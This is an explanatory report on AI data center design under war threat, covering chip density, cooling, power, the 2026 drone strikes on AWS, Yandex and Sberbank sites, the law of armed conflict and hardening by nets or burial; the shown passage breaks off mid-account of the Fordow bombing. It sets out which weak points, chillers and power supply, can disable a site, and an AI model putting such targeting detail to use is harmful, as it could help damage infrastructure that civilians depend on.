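# How the Threat of War Would Change the Physical Design of AI Infrastructure

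## What an AI data center is and why the largest ones are so concentrated

A data center is a building, or a campus of neighboring buildings, that houses computers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. An AI data center houses chips specialized for AI, mainly graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia and equivalents that Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei design for themselves. AI developers use these sites to create their models and run them for customers. The power capacity of the largest site has grown about fivefold since mid-2024, and most of the biggest sites are in the United States.

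Builders chose this concentrated design in peacetime, based on cost, speed and access to electricity. In 2026 attackers struck data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, and the United Arab Emirates began to redesign a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in response. This report examines which of the choices behind today's data centers builders would change if war seemed likely, and how those changes would affect the ability of operators, governments and rivals to oversee AI systems or shut them down.

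### Inside the building

The basic unit of an AI data center is the rack, a cabinet about the size of a refrigerator. Nvidia's NVL72, an industry standard, holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall, and takes up about half a square meter of floor. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10 kilowatts.

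A fast internal network joins the racks into a cluster, so thousands of chips can work on one task. An NVL72 rack has network ports with a combined speed of 28.8 terabits per second for traffic to other racks, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* The ports on seven such racks have about the same total capacity as MAREA, a submarine cable across the Atlantic. Other fiber lines carry data and users' requests into the site and answers out.

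Air cannot carry heat away fast enough at this density, so operators pump a liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a water circuit, which carries it outdoors to either cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates, or chillers, which blow outside air over refrigerator coils. This outdoor equipment needs open air, so it stands in long rows beside the building or on its roof, where a satellite can photograph it.

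Electricity usually arrives over high-voltage lines at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Some sites also have their own gas turbines. Diesel generators take over when the main supply fails. The plans for one of the data centers that Amazon is building for the AI developer Anthropic include 238 of them. According to Epoch AI, gigawatt-scale diesel generation could reach the threshold for a major permit under American air-pollution rules within a few hours of running, which in practice restricts it to short outages. A government could waive that rule in an emergency, but the site would still need a steady delivery of fuel.

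The size of an AI data center is commonly measured by its IT power or its computing capacity. IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, in megawatts. The whole facility needs 20 to 50 percent more, mostly for cooling. Computing capacity is the amount of AI calculation the hardware can do, and analysts often count it in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

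### Training and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the long calculation that sets these numbers from data. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests or to act. Training and inference place different demands on a building.

In training, the developer usually gives each of many groups of chips an identical copy of the model and a share of each batch of data. Each group calculates how the model's parameters should change to improve performance on its share. The groups then exchange and combine these proposed changes, called gradients, and make the same update to every copy before the next batch begins. This exchange is called synchronization. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy is spread over many chips, which have to pass intermediate results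 to one another while processing each batch.

The quantity of data is easy to underestimate. If a model has N parameters, each gradient value takes b bits and the link carries B bits per second, one exchange takes roughly

t = 2Nb / B

seconds, where the 2 covers sending results out and getting the combined result back. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to a model like DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with 671 billion parameters and about 235,000 updates over the whole run. On a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, with 32 bits per value, each update would take about eight days and the training about 5,000 years. Through the network ports of a single NVL72 rack, the same formula gives about a second and a half per update. Developers have since found ways to exchange less data, and to do it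 less often, but the calculation shows why they started by putting the chips close together.

In inference, copies of a model that serve different users don't need to exchange data, so they can run on different continents. Distance from the user hardly matters either, except for driverless cars and some video games. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Epoch AI calculates that even a data center on the Moon would add only about two seconds of delay.

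Even so, companies build very large sites for inference. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia that would eventually use power on a gigawatt scale. TechNode (2026) reported that the company intends to use the chips to serve users and has no current plan to train on them. Such a site can be explained by cheap power and economies of scale, but not by synchronization.

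Training and inference also overlap more than they used to. In reinforcement learning, now a major part of training, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. A growing part of training can therefore be spread across distant sites more easily than classic training can.

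Training a model produces a file of weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 671-billion-parameter model take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. Destroying a data center therefore removes computing capacity, but it eliminates the model only if nobody kept a copy elsewhere.

### Why builders prefer one large campus

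The technical reason for concentrating chips on one campus is that they have to stay synchronized. Every group of chips has to wait for the data exchange to finish, so a slow or broken link holds up the entire training run. Links within a campus are short, and the operator can lay, inspect and repair them on its own land. Each long-distance link adds a point of failure and complicates the software that schedules the work and saves its progress.

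Epoch AI estimated that a dedicated fiber network for a very large training run across many sites would add less than 1 percent to the cost of constructing the data centers. Permits are a greater obstacle than the price of the cable. A cable that crosses several states needs approval in each of them, and each additional data center needs its own local approval, so five 1-gigawatt sites need five local approvals while a single 5-gigawatt campus needs one.

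Labor and equipment are also easier to share on a single campus. About 3,000 people were working on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. A developer that builds in one place can move a workforce of that size from each finished hall to the next. Once the site is running, all the halls share the same technicians, spare parts, substation and power contract.

A single campus also keeps the most options open, which matters because a company that orders a building today does not know how its researchers will train models in three years. One site can run any training method that works across several, as well as methods that need too much communication to be split between sites.

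For now, builders can keep even the largest training runs at single sites, as they prefer. Epoch AI calculated that, if the trend of late 2025 continued, the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and that Microsoft's planned Fairwater campus would have twice that capacity. Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for those two years, but was not very confident, because a company that spreads its training across sites can use spare electricity wherever it finds it.

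### The difficulty of getting gigawatts in one place

The main limit on concentration is how much electricity a single site can get. John Ketchum, the chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". When Epoch AI searched for American gas power plants with unused capacity, the best location it found could spare about 800 megawatts.

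The grid limits how large a single campus can be. The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, and a campus that drew most of that would leave little for anyone else. Requests to connect a load of more than 200 megawatts took over 55 months to process. Utilities are also wary of giant campuses, because a utility that builds lines and power plants for one loses heavily if demand for AI falls or the tenant goes bankrupt. It could more easily replace the customers behind several smaller loads in different regions.

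Developers get around part of this by generating their own power. Stargate Abilene was planned to start on gas turbines at the site and connect to the grid as it grew. On-site generation is also limited, because gigawatts of gas generation require a large pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than one gigawatt of off-grid power. But Anson Ho and colleagues argue in a December 2025 essay, part of Epoch AI's *AI energy use* collection, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

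The record since then supports them, at least up to about one gigawatt, though sites of 5 or 10 gigawatts would be a harder test. Epoch AI found that the IT power of the largest site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It also found that the largest site's computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is faster because each generation of chips does more work per watt. So far, companies have responded to difficulty with power more by building their largest campuses in places such as Texas, with plentiful natural gas and lighter regulation, than by building smaller ones.

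### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its five largest by IT power are all American:

| Site | Owner | Main users | IT power (megawatts) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
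| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The figures also go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from early November, still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The largest site in its list of planned capacities, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

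The largest AI data center's share of the world's AI capacity has roughly doubled since December 2025, when Epoch AI put it at less than 2 percent, about 300,000 H100-equivalents out of 15.7 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You 2026) gave a world total of around 20 million in May, and Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled during 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it was near 35 million by late November, and Colossus 2, now the largest site, held about 4 percent of it. A rougher calculation from electricity gives about 3.5 percent. Colossus 2 has 8 percent of the IT power at the 99 sites Epoch AI now tracks, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview estimated in September that the 86 sites it then tracked had 44 percent of the world's computing capacity.

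No single building holds close to a majority of the world's AI capacity, but a developer that relies on two or three of these campuses would lose far more than 4 percent of its own capacity if it lost one. Ownership is much more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent what they use, so the company whose model runs in a building is often not the company that can cut the building's power.

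### The gap between the United States and China

China's largest sites are much smaller. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images, used the count to estimate power capacity, and then estimated which chips Huawei could have installed. In their search of Chinese data centers, only two others seemed likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei campus.

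An earlier estimate put Horinger's computing capacity at about 7 percent of Colossus 2's, when Epoch AI credited Colossus 2 with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Using the newer figure of 1.475 million for Colossus 2, the ratio is about 5.5 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

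The difference comes from a shortage of chips in China, not of electricity. American AI data centers were expected to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average power generation in the United States but only 2.5 percent in China. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and to the means of making them. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times. The operating part of Horinger has 14 percent of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 5.5 percent of its computing capacity, so each calculation there uses about two and a half times as much electricity.

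A smaller site can be as great a loss to its owner as a larger one. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had taken about 11 percent of the available Ascend 910C chips by August 2026. Its share of China's total capacity is lower because Chinese developers also use other chips. But 910Cs destroyed there would be slow to replace, while an American owner with access to Nvidia's far larger output could rebuild more easily.

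## What makes a data center a military target

An attacker with a limited supply of drones and missiles gets the most from a target with three properties: its loss hurts the enemy, the attacker can find and hit it, and the enemy needs a long time to replace it. A supply truck can be replaced quickly, and a submarine at sea is hard to find. Data centers can be found and hit, since Iran, Russia and Ukraine all hit them in 2026. Whether losing one hurts the enemy, and whether it takes long to replace, depends on what its computers were doing and whether the owner could do that work elsewhere.

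### Why a small drone can stop a large site

A data center cannot move, and it is hard to hide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* puts the historical average size at about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square meters), and the sites that serve the most advanced AI can be far larger. Most stand above ground. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) points out that their fences, cameras and access controls keep out spies and saboteurs on foot but do nothing against a drone. An article from Georgia Tech describes commercial data centers as relatively fragile and lacking their own air defenses.

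An attacker can disable a data center without reaching the chips, because the chips need electricity, cooling and a network connection, and losing any one of these stops the work. *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*, an article from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, lists the usual safeguards against ordinary failures: diesel generators for a power cut, several telecom providers in case one link breaks, and automatic fire suppression for a small fire. These work best when one thing goes wrong at a time, but an explosion can cut the power feed, wreck the generators and start a fire in the same minute.

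Attacking the cooling system may be the quickest way to stop a site, because the chillers and cooling towers stand outdoors and the chips cannot run for long without them. The waste heat from one NVL72 rack, about 100 kilowatts, would warm 100 liters of water by 14 degrees Celsius every minute. An operator who loses the outdoor equipment therefore has only minutes before even undamaged chips must shut down. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, said that knocking out "some of the chillers" can take a data center fully offline.

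Fire and the water used to put it out do further damage. After the March attacks in the Gulf, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings, disrupted the power supply and triggered fire suppression, which caused water damage.

Smoke can ruin equipment that the flames never reach. The data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, have traditionally used fans to draw outside air through filters and across the servers. In Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), republished from the science outlet T-invariant, four computing specialists explained how smoke drawn in this way can damage the servers. Soot contains conductive carbon, so particles that settle between closely spaced contacts can short-circuit a board. Combustion products also corrode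 the metal. The specialists thought liquid-cooled components would survive a fire better. New AI sites mostly use liquid cooling, so soot should be less of a danger to them, but they still depend on pumps and outdoor coolers.

A drone of the Iranian Shahed type carries tens of kilograms of explosive, enough to wreck a row of chillers or set a roof on fire but far too little to demolish a campus. The attacker can still shut down the site, and send another drone when repairs begin.

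### The attacks and threats in the Gulf

Before dawn on March 1, 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, suffered damage the same morning. The facilities went offline, and banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, this was the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure.

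Analysts disagree about what Iran intended. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the two Emirati sites, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and the drones could easily hit a building that large. The Georgia Tech article is more cautious. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and only a small portion of those that got through struck data centers. Others hit airports and hotels. Iran may therefore have chosen the data centers because they were convenient targets. Both accounts can be true, since Iran could have aimed at the data centers deliberately but chosen them mainly because they were easy to hit.

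Accounts of the damage in Bahrain conflict more sharply. RUSI attributes it to debris from a nearby strike, while Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the site deliberately, to find out what role such centers played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran had a reason to claim the hit even if it was unintended, because the claim warned other American companies in the region.

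The military value of the strikes is also uncertain. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's model Claude. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and there is no public evidence that the strikes affected the military's work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these buildings. It suggests Iran also wanted to deter foreign investors, use up its neighbors' air-defense stocks and make ordinary people feel the war's effects. Those aims would not require any military computing at the site.

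Attacks and threats from both sides continued for weeks. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a data center in Tehran belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah. On March 31 Iranian state media announced that Iran would target American companies, naming a dozen, including Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Palantir and Nvidia. The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day.

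In April Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, the AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. It would be one of the largest AI facilities in the world, while the buildings hit in March were general cloud sites. The original plan for the campus covered ten square miles, but the Emirates have begun to redesign it since the threat. In mid-October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

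### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a concentrated campaign against Ukrainian data centers in September 2026. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure*, attacks on September 23 damaged data centers that hosted equipment for two internet providers, disrupting internet access for about 100,000 households in Kyiv. The next day, Russian forces destroyed a data center housing the hosting company MiroHost's servers. On September 25 they damaged a site of the telecom company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup locations. Attacks in those days also forced another operator, Cosmonova, to shut its data center, which interrupted several television channels.

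Russia's Defense Ministry said it was striking data centers because they "process and transmit ..." for Ukraine's armed forces. The next day it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said Ukrainian authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Russia's aim was to weaken Ukraine's economy. Because Ukraine has thousands of internet providers, each strike caused only a local outage.

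Ukraine answered in October, and Kyiv called its strikes retaliation. Over four nights its drones hit three of the six data centers that Yandex operates:

- **Sasovo, night of October 7–8.** The strike started a fire and shut down the whole site, which housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers.
- **Kaluga, the following night.** The strike disabled several modules of Yandex's largest data center.
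- **Vladimir, night of October 10–11.** The site, which housed the third supercomputer, went completely offline.

Yandex provides search, email, maps, taxis, food delivery and payments to millions of Russians, and rents computers to other companies. After the first strike, the monitoring group NetBlocks measured Yandex's network connectivity at around 70 percent of normal (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). Problems spread during the day to a bank, the national railway and the classified ads site Avito. Meduza suggested that Yandex may have caused some of these later failures itself when it shifted work from Sasovo to its other servers.

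The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) found that Yandex services were disrupted in at least six countries. After the third strike, taxi drivers and couriers could not withdraw their earnings. Two federal systems, for veterinary oversight and for tracing pesticides, went into emergency mode.

On October 14 Ukrainian drones struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo. The bank had planned to install about 120,000 servers there, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Sberbank confirmed the attack and said all its services were operating normally, but users in Moscow, St. Petersburg and other regions reported online banking failures the same morning. An unfinished data center should not have been serving customers, so the failures may have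 had another cause, such as damage to nearby power or network equipment.

Five days later, on October 19, Russia escalated to a heavier weapon and hit another Datagroup site with a ballistic missile. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* reported the company's assessment that the facility was "damaged beyond repair". Datagroup again kept serving its customers from backup sites, whereas Yandex's customers lost services for days even though its drone-damaged buildings mostly still stood.

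### Everyday services and advanced AI

The first property of a good target is that its loss hurts the enemy. These attacks caused economic losses, mainly to civilians and businesses, but nobody has shown publicly that a strike on a data center in 2026 reduced an army's ability to fight.

The effect on advanced AI was smaller still. The Gulf sites that were struck were general cloud facilities, and their loss did not visibly slow any leading developer. Russia is not a leading AI power, and the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that it is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

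Russia's own AI work had more to lose, because all three Yandex supercomputers were in the buildings that Ukraine hit. Yandex uses them to train language models on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips from 2020 that are hard for Russia to replace because of export controls. In mid-October, the specialists in the T-invariant article thought smoke had probably damaged all three machines. They thought cleaning could take months and replacing ruined chips could take years.

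Yandex contradicted them on October 26, saying that the supercomputers were undamaged and that staff were setting them up again at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex has a commercial interest in saying so, but the specialists had no access to the machines and inferred the damage from the design of the cooling system. If Yandex is right, Russia lost weeks of computing time but kept the chips.

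The amount of computing power at risk was also tiny by international standards. The Insider puts the three machines' combined speed at 50.36 petaflops, which implies roughly 3,000 to 4,000 chips at the published speed of an A100, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Tennessee, has well over a thousand times as much computing power.

No attacker has yet hit a site of that class, so the 2026 cases provide little evidence of what such an attack would do. The potential loss is much greater, because a strike on Colossus 2 or on Huawei's campus at Horinger would remove capacity that a developer could not rent elsewhere the next day. Some strategists propose using the threat of sabotage to deter a rival's AI project.

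### How long recovery took

The third property, slow replacement, looks different for a service than for a building:

| Target | Weapon | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Emirates | Drones | After six months, AWS said it could not restore one of three zones |
| AWS, Bahrain | Disputed on March 1; a drone reported on April 1 | Effectively offline in mid-September |
| Datagroup, Kyiv, September | Drone | Services continued from backup sites |
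| Yandex, three sites | Drones | Main consumer services began to return within days; new equipment could take up to six months |
| Sberbank, Balakovo | Drones | Effect on the planned completion in early 2027 unclear |
| Datagroup, October | Ballistic missile | Site lost for good; services continued from backup sites |

Amazon uses "zone" to mean one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in the lost Emirati zone (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then, most customers had used copies to resume work elsewhere.

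Yandex's recovery shows how much customers' own backups matter. By November 10 the company had restored access to 97.16 percent of the customer data in its cloud, and Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimated that the rest could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex said that only customers without backups on its platform lost files. Yandex also withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

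Physical replacement was slow even for a rich company. Russia is short of servers, and market participants told the newspaper Kommersant that buying a large number before the end of 2026 would be nearly impossible. Amazon has much better access to equipment, but it still had sites offline half a year after the attack. This may be partly because rebuilding makes little sense while the attacker can strike again. Meduza raised that possibility for Sasovo and noted that the online retailer Wildberries had decided to spread its stock over smaller warehouses after Ukrainian strikes on its large ones.

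An AI developer would have a harder time recovering from the loss of a data center than a bank or an email provider would. A bank can run a backup of its records on ordinary rented servers. To resume a large training run, a developer needs the model's saved state, which is cheap to copy, and a second cluster of comparable size. Few such clusters exist, and a spare costs as much as the original.

### When the law of war permits an attack

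The main treaty on targeting is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but most governments treat its central targeting rules as customary law, which binds every state.

Article 52 permits attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The treaty treats every other object as civilian.

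A data center that an army runs for its own operations easily meets both conditions, while one that a cloud company runs for banks and shops does not. But armed forces also rent commercial computing. Ukraine hosts Delta, its battlefield management system, on the public cloud, and RUSI notes that the American military's Maven system runs on AWS. The law has no intermediate category for data centers that serve both military and civilian customers. Military use can make a data center a military objective even if most of its customers are civilians, and the building regains its protection when that use ends.

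An outsider can rarely tell which case applies. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where each client's work runs, and they can move the work between buildings. Article 57 still requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective before striking it. Iran's stated reason for the Bahrain strike, to discover whether the site served the enemy's forces, is hard to reconcile with this rule.

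The justifications Russia and Ukraine gave also have problems. Russia's claim about intelligence data would make a data center a military objective only if it were true of that site. Kyiv said it hit Yandex in retaliation, but that is not enough by itself, because Article 52 also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would need to show that each site contributed to Russian military action.

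Economic importance alone does not satisfy the treaty's definition. The United States reads the rule more broadly and includes objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war, but many legal scholars reject that reading. For AI, much depends on the word "purpose", which lawyers understand as intended future use. A hall that runs a model for an army's targeting staff is a straightforward case. It is harder to justify attacking a campus that trains a general model the army might rent a year later, because the treaty requires the advantage from destroying it to be definite. A government that expected its rival's next model to decide a war would argue that the advantage was definite.

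Article 51 forbids attacking even a military objective if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". RUSI includes outages, lost data and effects on other infrastructure in this calculation, and concludes that even American or Israeli military work at the Gulf sites would not necessarily have justified the harm.

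Not all of those losses clearly count, because the treaty refers to death, injury and damage to objects. Deaths that an attacker could foresee from a hospital losing its computers would count, but a day without card payments probably would not. Whether lost data counts is disputed. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts did not consider data an "object" in the treaty's sense. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that this view would leave a serious gap in protection. Under the majority view, the loss of roughly 100,000 terabytes of Yandex customers' data might count for little beyond the damage to the servers that held it.

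The defender also has duties under Article 58, which requires each side, "to the maximum extent feasible", to keep civilian objects under its control away from military objectives and to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. A government does the opposite when it runs military software in a shared commercial building or in an office block in the middle of a city. Deliberately mixing military and civilian systems so that an attack would harm more civilians would breach the duty. The attacker would still be bound by the rule on excessive harm.

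This duty favors separate military data centers, and American rules already require some separation. Researchers at the legal journal Just Security, quoted in the Georgia Tech article, noted that cloud companies must store government and military data within the country or on Defense Department bases unless they get special authorization. These rules are a reason to doubt that the struck Gulf sites held such data. Separation has to begin in peacetime, because a government cannot build a second set of data centers in the first week of a war. It gives the civilian site a stronger claim to protection, but it also makes the military site a clear and lawful target, and neither site gets the full savings of a shared campus.

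## Protecting a single site by burial, air defense or distance

The law of war protects a data center only if the attacker obeys it, so a builder who expects war also needs physical protection. To keep the savings of a single large campus, the builder can strengthen the buildings, shoot down incoming weapons, or choose a site the enemy has trouble reaching.

### Walls, roofs and nets

Besides fences and cameras, many data centers have blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry, and barriers against vehicles, according to Jones's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (2026). A security consultant told Jones that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority".

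In late October 2026, after the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank, Russia's Digital Development Ministry approved recommendations for protecting every existing and planned data center in the country from drones. According to *Серверы уходят в бункеры. Российский интернет готовится к новой реальности* (Antipov, 2026), the ministry sorts critical sites by how much harm their loss would do. It prefers bunkers or rock for sites whose loss would interrupt key state functions for an hour or more. Sites that serve important regional or industrial systems can stay in solid buildings above ground, and corporate sites can use ordinary buildings. The ministry has not said publicly which recommendations will become mandatory.

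For existing sites, the ministry recommends nets, sensors, jamming equipment, and reinforced structures around the server halls, cooling and power supply. A net makes a drone explode several meters short of its target, which helps because blast pressure falls steeply with distance. Air passes through a net, so an operator can hang one over the chillers, where a concrete roof would trap the heat. Concrete walls stop fragments from a nearby explosion. Ukraine similarly protects grid transformers with wire baskets of stone against fragments and concrete enclosures against direct drone hits.

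These measures work against small drones and near misses. A ballistic missile can carry about half a tonne of explosive and arrives at several times the speed of sound, so a net or an ordinary concrete roof will not stop it. Russia used such a missile against Datagroup in October, less than a month after hitting another of the company's sites with a drone. Good protection against drones may lead an attacker to use heavier weapons, though it has fewer of them.

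Antipov cites Russian experts who estimate that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a site. The percentage should be lower for an AI campus, where chips account for much of the cost, because the price of a net depends on the area it covers, not the value of the equipment under it.

### Bunkers, mines and tunnels

Rock protects a building far better than a concrete roof, and a few companies already run data centers inside it. All of them are small by the standards of AI:

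- **Pionen, Stockholm.** The internet provider Bahnhof uses a former civil-defense bunker under about 30 meters of granite, with roughly 1.5 megawatts of cooling.
- **Rennesøy, Norway.** Green Mountain uses a former NATO ammunition store with a capacity of about 25 megawatts, and cools it with water from a fjord.
- **Lefdal, Norway.** A former mineral mine, also cooled from a fjord, has room for up to 200 megawatts according to its owners' plans. That is about a sixth of the IT power of Colossus 2.

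More underground data centers have been proposed in Russia. Rostelecom, the country's largest internet provider, is in talks with the mining company Nornickel about building one, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). Sources told the newspaper Vedomosti that going underground could protect a site from drones and certain missile strikes. A regional governor has proposed putting data centers in open-pit coal mines, with public parks on top as camouflage, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026). Rostelecom treats burial as the last layer of protection, after backup copies and spreading computers over several sites.

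Larry Hall, who owns an American bunker company, told Jones that a new nuclear-hardened data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one above ground. This price excludes the energy supply, cooling and servers. He estimated that construction takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground.

At Hall's price, burying an AI campus would add roughly 7 to 11 percent to its cost. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, planned about 4 million square feet of buildings for 1.2 gigawatts, or 3.3 million square feet per gigawatt. An underground shell of that size would cost about $6.7 billion, half of which would be the extra cost of burial. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a research group in Washington, puts the full cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at $30–50 billion in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's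 Grand AI Plans* (2026). Hall sells much smaller bunkers, so the true price of a gigawatt-scale cavern could be very different.

If the estimate is even roughly right, the delay may be a bigger obstacle than the money. The largest site's computing capacity doubles every seven months, so a developer that waits an extra year for a cavern falls behind its competitors. An underground hall is also harder to maintain and expand.

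### Why a buried site still needs the surface

Almost all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, so a 1-gigawatt site has to release about 1 gigawatt of heat for as long as it runs. Evaporating a kilogram of water at the temperature of a cooling tower takes about 2.4 million joules. If the site relied on evaporation alone, it would need

10⁹ ÷ (2.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 417 kilograms of water per second,

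or about 36,000 tonnes a day. The vapor also has to leave the mountain.

Cooling with dry air would need large openings. If the air warms by 10 degrees Celsius as it passes through, the site needs roughly 85,000 cubic meters of it every second. Even at 10 meters per second, that flow would need an intake of about 8,500 square meters, larger than a soccer field, and an exhaust at least as large.

During an attack, the operator could try to keep the heat underground by warming a reservoir. This would work for a few hours at most, because each day's heat would warm about 690,000 tonnes of water by 30 degrees. Piping the heat into deep water, as the Norwegian mines can, works better because a drone cannot reach it there. Cooling a gigawatt this way would take about 25 cubic meters of seawater per second, the flow of a small river. Few places have a suitable mine next to a deep fjord and a gigawatt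 of spare electricity.

The power supply has the same weakness. High-voltage lines and their substation usually stand in the open, and backup generators need air and an exhaust even in a cavern. This surface equipment also shows in satellite images, so burial doesn't hide the site. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, adds that the need for power and water makes even undisclosed locations easy to discover.

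### The attack on Fordow

The best-known attack on a deeply buried site is the US bombing of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow on June 22, 2025. Iran had built the plant inside a mountain, under an estimated 80 to 90 meters of rock. American B-2 bombers dropped twelve GBU-57 bombs on it. Each weighs 13.6 tonnes and, by public estimates, penetrates about 60 meters of earth, so one bomb probably could not have reached the plant.

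Four days later, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the planners had dealt with the depth by aiming six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete shortly before the attack. The first bomb at each shaft was to remove the cover, the next four were to fall down the shaft and explode inside the complex, and the sixth was a spare.

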